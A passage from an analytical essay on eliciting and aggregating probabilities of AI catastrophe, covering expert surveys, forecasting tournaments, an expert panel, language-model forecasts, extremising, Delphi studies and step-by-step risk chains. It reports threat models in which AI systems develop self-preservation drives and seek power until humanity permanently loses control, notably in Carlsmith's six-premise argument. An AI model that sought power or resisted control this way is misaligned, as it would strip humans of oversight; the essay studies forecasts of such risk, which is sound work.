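The ranges were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%, with the middle one labelled "roughly a coin flip". If people picked ranges at random, the median would be in the 40–60% range, the mean of the midpoints would be 50%, and 57% of answers would be at 40% or higher. Before the talk, the audience's mean was 50.5%, and 57% chose 40% or higher.

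Respondents seem to have chosen deliberately, because 61% picked the same range again after the event, when chance would give about 14%. But unsure respondents may have started from the middle of the scale, and only 17% had said they were very or completely confident in their first answer. An audience with sincere beliefs spread evenly around 50% would also give the same results. A researcher could test between these two explanations by giving half of an audience a scale with most of its ranges below 5% and checking whether that half's median is lower than the other's.

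### Why the mean is three times the median

The researchers' answers to the general extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the highest quarter must have averaged at least 30%.

As a simplified example, if three quarters of researchers said 5% and the rest said 50%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.25%. The high answers could come from sincere belief, but they could also come from people who meant "I don't know", or from carelessness or insensitivity that affected only some researchers.

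If all researchers were equally insensitive, the gap between mean and median would instead shrink, because the line m = τ + σP multiplies it by σ. If σ were 0.8, the 11-point gap in the answers would come from a 14-point gap in beliefs. A large gap is therefore not a sign that researchers in general are insensitive.

A low median doesn't show that the researchers are sensitive either. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that "5%" is unlikely to stand for a far smaller belief, since a person who believes 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but insensitivity can raise an answer without any rounding. Someone with τ = 0.04 and σ = 0.92 who believes 1% would answer 4.9%.

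Researchers may also simply disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always switch it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. If one group has good reasons for a low probability and the other for a high one, the mean can be far above the median without any distortion.

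Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But the link is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. And because Field asked for agreement on a five-point scale, the answers can't show whether anyone's probabilities add up to 100%.

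None of these surveys could detect ambiguity aversion. Respondents did not choose between bets, and the question about five outcomes required their probabilities to total 100%, which would hide any shortfall. But the 2023 data can help explain the answers of 50%, because the anonymised responses are public and each person answered in two formats. If the people who gave extinction a 50% chance gave "extremely bad" outcomes only 10% or 20%, their 50% was probably not a firm belief.

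## What do superforecaster tournaments and standing panels show?

The researchers who answered these surveys spent a few minutes on each question, and few had any record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 more practised people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Eighty were superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy on resolved questions, and 89 were experts on AI or another danger to humanity.

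The forecasters gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers, in four stages. The institute paid prizes for persuasive reasons. It could not wait until 2100 to grade the long-run forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and from a summary of the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar:

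| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, and the institute reports that few people changed their minds.

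### Percentages and one-in-X odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples of known odds, including those of a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

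The respondents' median probability of extinction fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, which is lower than the chance that a given baby will become US president. Their median for extinction caused by AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million. The original medians were 750,000 times as high as the later ones for extinction in general and 600,000 times as high for extinction caused by AI.

The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it's impossible to tell which change affected the answers. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed testing them separately by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and giving another the 1-in-X scale with only common examples, such as a die landing on five.

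It is also unclear which answer was closer to what people believed. Hardly anyone thinks of writing 0.00001% in a box marked "%", but someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may conclude that they are expected to give a very large X. Still, a fixed amount of likelihood insensitivity can't account for both answers, so whatever kept the percentages high depended on how the institute asked the question. In the linear model, where τ is the floor, the median respondent's τ could be as high as 2% based on the percentages, but no higher than 1 in 30 million based on the 1-in-X answers.

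An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's forecasters than among the public, because the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters were more fluent in probability. The reply was that the public had shifted by six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller shift among experts would be large. If they moved by only four, their 3% would become 0.0003%. Nobody seems to have published the same test on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the size of the public's shift is a reason to distrust the exact level of any small percentage.

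### How accurate were the forecasters?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

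On AI, both groups expected too little progress. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
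| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these forecasts would have been more accurate if it had been closer to 50%. The superforecasters' errors about AI therefore did not come from a reluctance to give low probabilities.

The pattern has continued. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these famous open problems in mathematics.

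The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are not good evidence that their higher estimates of catastrophe are also better. They overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expect more change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Forecasting fast progress is also different from forecasting catastrophe. Across the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

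That missing correlation also bears on ambiguity. Many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so a forecaster who overstated every small probability would have lost points on them. If the people most worried about extinction were worried because they inflate small probabilities in general, they should have been less accurate, and they weren't. This is only moderate evidence because there were few questions, pulling probabilities towards the middle would have improved accuracy on the AI questions, and von Gaudecker and colleagues found that insensitivity carries over only partly from one subject to another.

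### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel offers newer figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute also asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

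| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid | Weight on "rapid" that gives the middle figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 38% |

Each unconditional figure lies between the two conditional ones, as it should. If an expert is coherent and thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, their unconditional answer must lie between their two conditional answers or equal one of them. If this is true of every expert, it is also true of the medians, because raising everyone's number can't lower the median.

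The last column is my reader's arithmetic rather than the panel's own forecast:

 it shows how much weight "rapid" would need if slow and rapid were the only possibilities. The weight should then be the same in every row, since it is the chance of one thing, rapid progress by 2030. The rise to 38% isn't a contradiction, though, because there are also possibilities between slow and rapid, and the three medians in a row may come from three different people.

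Passing this test says nothing about insensitivity. Suppose an expert gives a weight *w* to rapid progress, so that their belief is *w*R + (1 − *w*)L, where R and L are the chances of catastrophe under rapid and slow progress. If every answer follows the line τ + σP, then

τ + σ[*w*R + (1 − *w*)L] = *w*(τ + σR) + (1 − *w*)(τ + σL),

so the distorted answers fit together exactly as well as the true beliefs. To catch the distortion, the institute would have to ask about separate scenarios and add up the answers.

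It would also have to add them up person by person, because the scenario medians need not sum to the median total, even when every expert's forecasts are coherent. Suppose three experts each put the total chance of catastrophe at 6%, but each assigns all of it to a different one of three scenarios. The median for every scenario is 0%, while the median total is 6%. If each expert instead gives 5% to each of two scenarios, so that every scenario gets 5% from two experts, the three medians sum to 15% and the median total is 10%.

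For the same reason, subtracting the panel's 5% for AI from its 10% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 doesn't give the risk from everything else. The institute instead calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent and then took the median, which was about two thirds if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The panel's estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 for a similar event, although AI has advanced a lot since then. The most likely reason is that the institute chose different experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI.

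### Answers too small for the straight line

In Henkel's weather bets, the index of insensitivity was 0.46 even for the nearer dates. For someone with no ambiguity aversion, that means σ = 0.54 and τ = 0.23, so they would give at least a 23% chance to anything they considered possible. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a one-in-a-million chance. At least half of the superforecasters therefore had a τ of one in a million or less. The panel's 0.08% allows a larger τ, but even that could account for only a small part of its 2% by 2050.

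The simple linear model with laboratory-sized values is therefore wrong for these forecasters. The model's added constant should also distort the smallest answers most, making the ratio between the figures for rapid and slow progress smallest in 2030. But the panel's figure for rapid progress is 12.5 times its figure for slow progress in 2030, and only five times in 2050 and 2100.

The published medians don't rule out a curved form of insensitivity, in which forecasters compress their answers on the scale of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster's stated odds equal the believed odds raised to the power 0.8. A belief of 50% stays at 50%, but 1% becomes 2.5%, 0.1% becomes 0.4%, and 0.0001% becomes 0.0016%. Answers can still be arbitrarily small, but the rarest events are the most exaggerated, by a factor of 16 in the last case. On this account,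 a superforecaster who says 0.4% really believes 0.1%.

### Skill, format or belief

Both groups answered the same questions on the same scale, so the format can explain why the superforecasters' figures were so much lower than the experts' only if the experts were more easily swayed by it. The background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Experts may have stayed near that figure while superforecasters were more willing to depart from it. One participant, who put the chance of extinction at 22%, suspected instead that people treated well-known estimates of around 10% as a ceiling. Because every forecaster could see the list, we can't tell from the tournament whether it raised or lowered anyone's estimate.

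Skill is a better candidate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics into coarser categories. This made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' fine distinctions contained real information. A forecaster can learn to tell 60% from 70% by seeing how a few hundred questions turn out, but learning to tell one in ten thousand from one in a million takes far more questions than anyone has answered.

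The best evidence that the two sides simply believe different things comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study conducted in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Over that time, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% among the concerned experts.

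The gap survived 80 hours of work, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so carelessness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for it. The two groups agreed about how capable AI was likely to become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

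When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30% and the concerned group's rose from 20% to 40%. The sceptics were therefore responding to the question, not giving tiny numbers out of habit whenever they were asked about AI. The concerned group's smaller rise fits its view that the danger is concentrated in this century. The project had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so its results don't show how common either view is.

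In the original tournament, people who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which fits insensitivity better. A general tendency to overstate small chances would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that civilisation is fragile. A researcher could separate the two by asking the same people about unlikely events that are harmless or pleasant. Only the tendency to overstate would raise their probabilities for those events.

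Belief seems to me the wrong thing to dismiss here:

 the two sides could say exactly where they parted company, and no distortion of numbers would put their dates for the handover to AI four centuries apart. Differences in skill and format may well change how large each side's figure is, but they are unlikely to have created the disagreement.

### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI systems. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, takes the median forecast of four leading language models. On 10 September the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

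The median of 6% is three times the expert panel's and slightly above what the panel expects if progress is rapid. The models' forecasts are coherent in one simple respect, since they are higher at every date for a catastrophe from any cause (8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100) than for one caused by AI.

It is disputed how much weight the models' forecasts deserve. The institute points out that a model reached parity with superforecasters on its forecasting test, ForecastBench, in July 2026. *The Copier Line* disputes what that parity means. On questions taken from prediction markets, the test gives models the current market price, and none of the 527 forecasters that the article checked beat that price after it corrected for the number of comparisons. No reliable market price exists for a catastrophe in 2050, so a model that does well on the test by staying close to the market price could not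 use that method here.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that have accelerating growth and might suddenly change course. AI progress could well be such a quantity, so more capable models may also do worse on this type of question. The four models' forecasts are also not independent. Each model does its own research on the web, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and can find the same published estimates as the others.

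Very little is known about ambiguity attitudes in these forecasts. Nobody seems to have tested whether the AIRO models prefer known odds to unknown ones when the unknown event is an AI catastrophe, and it isn't obvious what prize a researcher should offer a language model. Additivity is easier to test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) took questions from ForecastBench and asked models for the probability of each event, of its complement, and of versions with a different threshold. It asked some of these in a chat that still contained the earlier answer. There, a model can make an event and its complement sum to 100% by subtracting its earlier answer from 100%, so separate chats are a harder test.

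Researchers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times in separate chats, where it has no memory of its earlier answers. This isn't possible with a human panel, because a person who has just said 6% will remember it. Repeating the question this way would show how much of a forecast is random error, and whether splitting "catastrophe" into five categories raises the total.

### Pooling and extremising

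The tournament, the panel and AIRO all report medians. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's on the resolved questions. A few stray answers of 50% also barely change a median.

The median is unstable when a group splits in two. If all 11 sceptics in the 2023 project had said 0.12% and all 11 concerned experts 20%, one more sceptic would have made the median 0.12%, and one more concerned expert would have made it 20%. The mean would have been 10.1% and hardly changed with the extra person, but it would have been determined almost entirely by the high answers.

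A common compromise is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst turns each probability into odds *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*).

For the split group this gives 1.7%. It treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as one from 1% to 10%, which suits rare events. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%, and some of the tournament's superforecasters did answer 0%. The same 22 opinions can yield 1.7% or 10.1% depending on the pooling method, and most readers of the headline figure never hear about that choice.

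Forecasting teams often extremise the pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit finely tuned pooling methods with part of the success of the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a large tournament on world politics.

Extremising exactly reverses the curved insensitivity described above. If forecasters report their odds raised to the power 0.8, beliefs of 90% and 1% are reported as 85% and 2.5%. Raising the reported odds to the power 1.25 restores 90% and 1%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

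A second reason to extremise, unrelated to insensitivity, is that forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they shared their evidence, both would move to 16 to 1, or 94%. The geometric mean of their odds gives only 80%, but extremising it with *a* = 2 gives 94%.

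Neither argument carries over safely to rare events, where a modest change in *a* has an enormous effect:

| Pooled forecast | *a* = 1.25 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (panel's superforecasters: AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050) | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| 6% (AIRO: AI catastrophe by 2050) | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| 2% (panel's experts: AI catastrophe by 2050) | 0.77% | 0.29% | 0.04% |
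| 0.38% (tournament's superforecasters: AI extinction by 2100) | 0.09% | 0.02% | 0.001% |

With *a* = 2, the 70% forecast rises by a fifth, while the 2% forecast falls by a factor of 48. An analyst can choose *a* for questions about elections or wars by checking which value would have worked best on hundreds of past forecasts, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check against.

Extremising can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 3%. Each piece of evidence roughly triples the odds, so together they imply a probability of about 8.7%. Extremising the pooled 3% with *a* = 2 instead gives 0.1%, because the method treats any forecast below one half as evidence against the event, even when the forecasters have raised it from a lower starting estimate.

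## What happens in Delphi studies and step-by-step risk models?

People arguing in a group often defer to its most confident or famous member. To avoid this, the Delphi method has each expert answer alone and give reasons. The organisers then share the answers and reasons anonymously, and the experts answer again. Anyone who misread a question can correct their answer, so the disagreement left after the last round is more likely to be genuine.

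A Delphi study can't do much about an error that all its experts share. If they all overstate small probabilities in the same way, their colleagues' answers will seem to confirm their own.

### A hundred points for each risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce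 the risks.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

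If nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. All 24 have at least a 5% chance even with pragmatic efforts.

These numbers are far above the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for 2030, but the panel was forecasting the death of more than a tenth of humanity. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy.

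An ignorance prior over five levels would give each one 20%, and the highest average is suspiciously close to that. But an equal split would make the average severity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and for dangerous capabilities it was 3.49, so the experts didn't simply split their points evenly.

Partition dependence also can't explain why the highest average is so high. It pulls answers towards 20%, so if every expert put the same weight λ on the ignorance prior, an average answer of 21.5% would come from an average belief slightly above 21.5%. The smaller figures are more doubtful, because with λ = 0.25, an expert who believes the chance is 6.7% answers 10%, and one who believes it is close to zero answers about 5%.

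### Adding up the risks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, gives the result for the 18 risks as its first takeaway. Readers may well wonder how likely at least one of the 24 risks is to become catastrophic.

The expected number of catastrophic domains is the sum of their probabilities, however strongly they are correlated. With at least 10% for 18 domains and at least 5% for the other six, that is

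18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

If the averages are right, we should therefore expect at least 2.1 domains to become catastrophic within five years. If the domains were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%.

These figures are conservative because they include even the most severe risks at only 10%. With the published averages for the five risks in the table, the expected number of catastrophes rises to 2.5 and the chance of at least one to 93%.

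Correlation lowers that chance, but not below 21.5%, the probability for dangerous capabilities alone. For it to be that low, other domains would have to become catastrophic only when dangerous capabilities did. An expected number of 2.1 catastrophic domains would then require about ten to become catastrophic together, on average (2.1 ÷ 0.215 = 9.8), and an expected number of 2.5 would require nearly twelve.

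### How far overlap explains the total

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. They did not ask experts for that probability, and they expect catastrophes in different domains to be correlated. They also say the domains overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They describe the averages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and say that 10% is a reference level with no special significance.

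Much of this is persuasive. Several of the domains are causes of harm rather than types of harm. Suppose a company rushes out a powerful AI to beat a competitor, regulators are too slow to stop it, and a terrorist uses it to make a virus that kills two million people. That event could count as a catastrophe in four domains: competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. It is harder to think of an event that would count in ten. The environmental harm from data centres and the devaluation of creative work, for example, have little to do with the virus attack.

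Overlap is also a less convincing explanation because the study's supplementary material describes the 24 categories as mutually exclusive by design, since experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. An expert who read the categories that way would have counted the virus only once.

The categories belong to seven broader groups, such as misinformation and malicious use. Suppose that within each group, the less likely catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does, but the groups are independent. The table gives the averages for four groups' most severe risks, and the other three groups must have at least 5% each. Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 62%. Overlap within the groups would therefore explain some of the total, but a catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

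Another objection is that the 24 averages come from different groups of people. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects. Suppose, for example, that there were 24 groups of specialists, and each would give 15% to its own domain and 3% to each of the others. The published averages would sum to 360%, but any one expert's probabilities would sum to only 84%.

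The real experts were less specialised than that. The rater counts for the domains add up to about 2,300, so the average expert rated roughly eight domains. Specialisation may still have raised the total, but probably by less than in the example.

The experts may also sincerely believe that a catastrophe of this kind is likely. One of them wrote that it would be hard to keep the harm from biased AI below $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic efforts. Five years at that rate would come to $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophic loss. Someone who reads the scale this way could, without contradiction, put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 90% and still think human extinction is very unlikely.

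The total of 2.1 is therefore not a contradiction, unlike the total of 164% that doctors in Tel Aviv gave to mutually exclusive outcomes. But likelihood insensitivity could explain much of the total, because every separate answer adds another τ. With τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.9, the 24 copies of τ add 1.2 to the expected number of catastrophes. Beliefs that sum to 1.0 would then produce answers that sum to 2.1.

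Even that τ may be too high for some raters, but the published averages don't rule it out. The lowest average in the table is 7%, for competitive dynamics with pragmatic efforts, so τ averaged at most 7% among the experts who rated that domain.

### What would settle it

The data are public, so a researcher could resolve some of these questions without a new survey. They could start by adding up each expert's probabilities separately. If experts who rated many domains gave about as much probability to each as those who rated few, combining specialists' answers would be a poor explanation for the high total. The individual answers would also show whether a few very high ones raised the averages, and how many experts gave 20 points to every level or used the same five numbers for every risk.

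Comparing the rounds would be less informative, because Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the form with each expert's earlier answers. Experts might have left a number unchanged because they still believed it or because they didn't care to edit it.

Reanalysis couldn't show what the experts would have answered with different categories. To find out, a researcher could randomly give half of a new group the original five levels and the other half six, splitting "catastrophic" in two at 100 million deaths or some comparable loss. An expert who believes that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and has λ = 0.25 would give "catastrophic" 8.75% with five levels, but would give the two catastrophic levels a total of 12.1% with six. An expert with the same belief and no partition dependence would answer 5% in both cases.

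Another version could replace the 24 domains with the seven broader groups. If insensitivity had inflated the original total, the new total should be lower, because the experts would add τ seven times instead of 24.

A researcher could also ask each expert for the chance that at least one domain becomes catastrophic, and for the number they would expect to become catastrophic if at least one did. These answers are enough for an exact check, because

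expected number = chance of at least one × expected number if at least one happens.

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that at least one of the 24 domains will be affected, and expects four to be affected on average if any are. That expert's 24 separate probabilities should then sum to 1.2. If they sum to 2.4, correlation and overlap can't explain the gap, because the expert already accounted for both in the first two answers.

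### Multiplying instead of adding

Many analyses of AI risk break one catastrophe into steps that all have to happen. The analyst estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies:

P(all *n* steps) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(*n* given all the earlier steps).

This formula is exact if the conditional probabilities are right. But insensitivity can distort the product in either direction. Take the same illustrative expert as before, with τ = 0.125 and σ = 0.65, and a chain of six steps:

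| Belief about each step | Answer for each step | Product of beliefs | Product of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 53% | 13% |
| 20% | 25.5% | 0.006% | 0.027% |

The product is about a quarter of what it should be for the likely steps and about four times what it should be for the unlikely ones. This expert understates the probability of steps that are more likely than τ/(1 − σ), which is 36% here, and overstates the probability of less likely steps.

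The same attitude can therefore lead experts to overstate the risk from a long list of unlikely scenarios and understate the risk from a long chain of likely steps. An expert who answers 50% to every question because they have no idea would say 50% if asked directly about a six-step catastrophe. If they were asked about each step instead, their answers would multiply to 1.6%, which looks like a confident forecast that the catastrophe won't happen.

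The number of steps matters even if the expert's belief about the whole catastrophe stays the same. The next table assumes that the illustrative expert believes the total chance is 5%, and that the analyst divides it into equally likely steps:

| Number of steps | Belief about each step | Answer for each step | Product of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (asked directly) | 5% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 22% | 27% | 7.3% |
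| 3 | 37% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 61% | 52% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 78% | 63% | 0.4% |

Three steps give almost the right answer, but only because each step's probability happens to be close to the crossover point. An analyst who doesn't know the expert's τ and σ can't choose the number of steps that would make the errors cancel.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known chain of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070, people permanently lose power to AI systems that they can't control. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

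| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
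| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He anticipated the problem with long chains, writing that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises will tend to lower the result. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is also about 5%. In two other versions, he phrased each premise as things going well, and again got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

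As Carlsmith admits, these checks are weaker than they look, because he deliberately made his answers consistent and had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A fairer test would randomly assign people to answer the six-premise version, the three-premise version or the direct question. If insensitivity affects the answers and the participants resemble the illustrative expert, the group asked the direct question should give the highest probability and the group given six premises the lowest.

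The illustrative values don't fit Carlsmith's answers. With τ = 0.125 and σ = 0.65, the highest probability anyone could give to an uncertain event is 77.5%, but he gave 80% and 95% to two of his premises. If he had no ambiguity aversion and his answers followed a straight line, an answer of 95% would require τ to be at most 0.05 and σ at least 0.9. Correcting his six answers for insensitivity with those limiting values raises their product only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The change is small because most of his answers are close enough to 50% to need little correction, and some of the corrections offset each other.

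By comparison, Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. For this chain, ordinary instability matters much more than the largest insensitivity his answers allow.

A chain can also come out too low because people don't fully update on the earlier steps when they estimate the later ones. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance if the first happens. The probability of both is 45%. Someone who forgets to update after the first step would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%. Carlsmith lists this as a separate danger, and it would occur even if the person judged each step's overall probability perfectly.

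His estimate is also a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind even if one of the premises were false. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to allow for that.

Asking about the conclusion directly is not necessarily better. As Carlsmith points out, a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Someone who sees only the conclusion may imagine one vivid story and forget that it has six parts. Support theory would predict this, since a vivid story brings more evidence to mind. If the direct estimate is higher than the product of the step probabilities, an analyst still has to find out which of the two is wrong.

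### Experts on cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a Delphi study to supply the numbers for a step-by-step risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts about one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attacker attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. To get the probability of success, the model multiplies the conditional probabilities of steps such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

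Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how each part of the model would change if attackers had AI that could solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Covering all ten parts for all five tasks would have required 50 estimates per person in each of the two rounds. Between the rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters.

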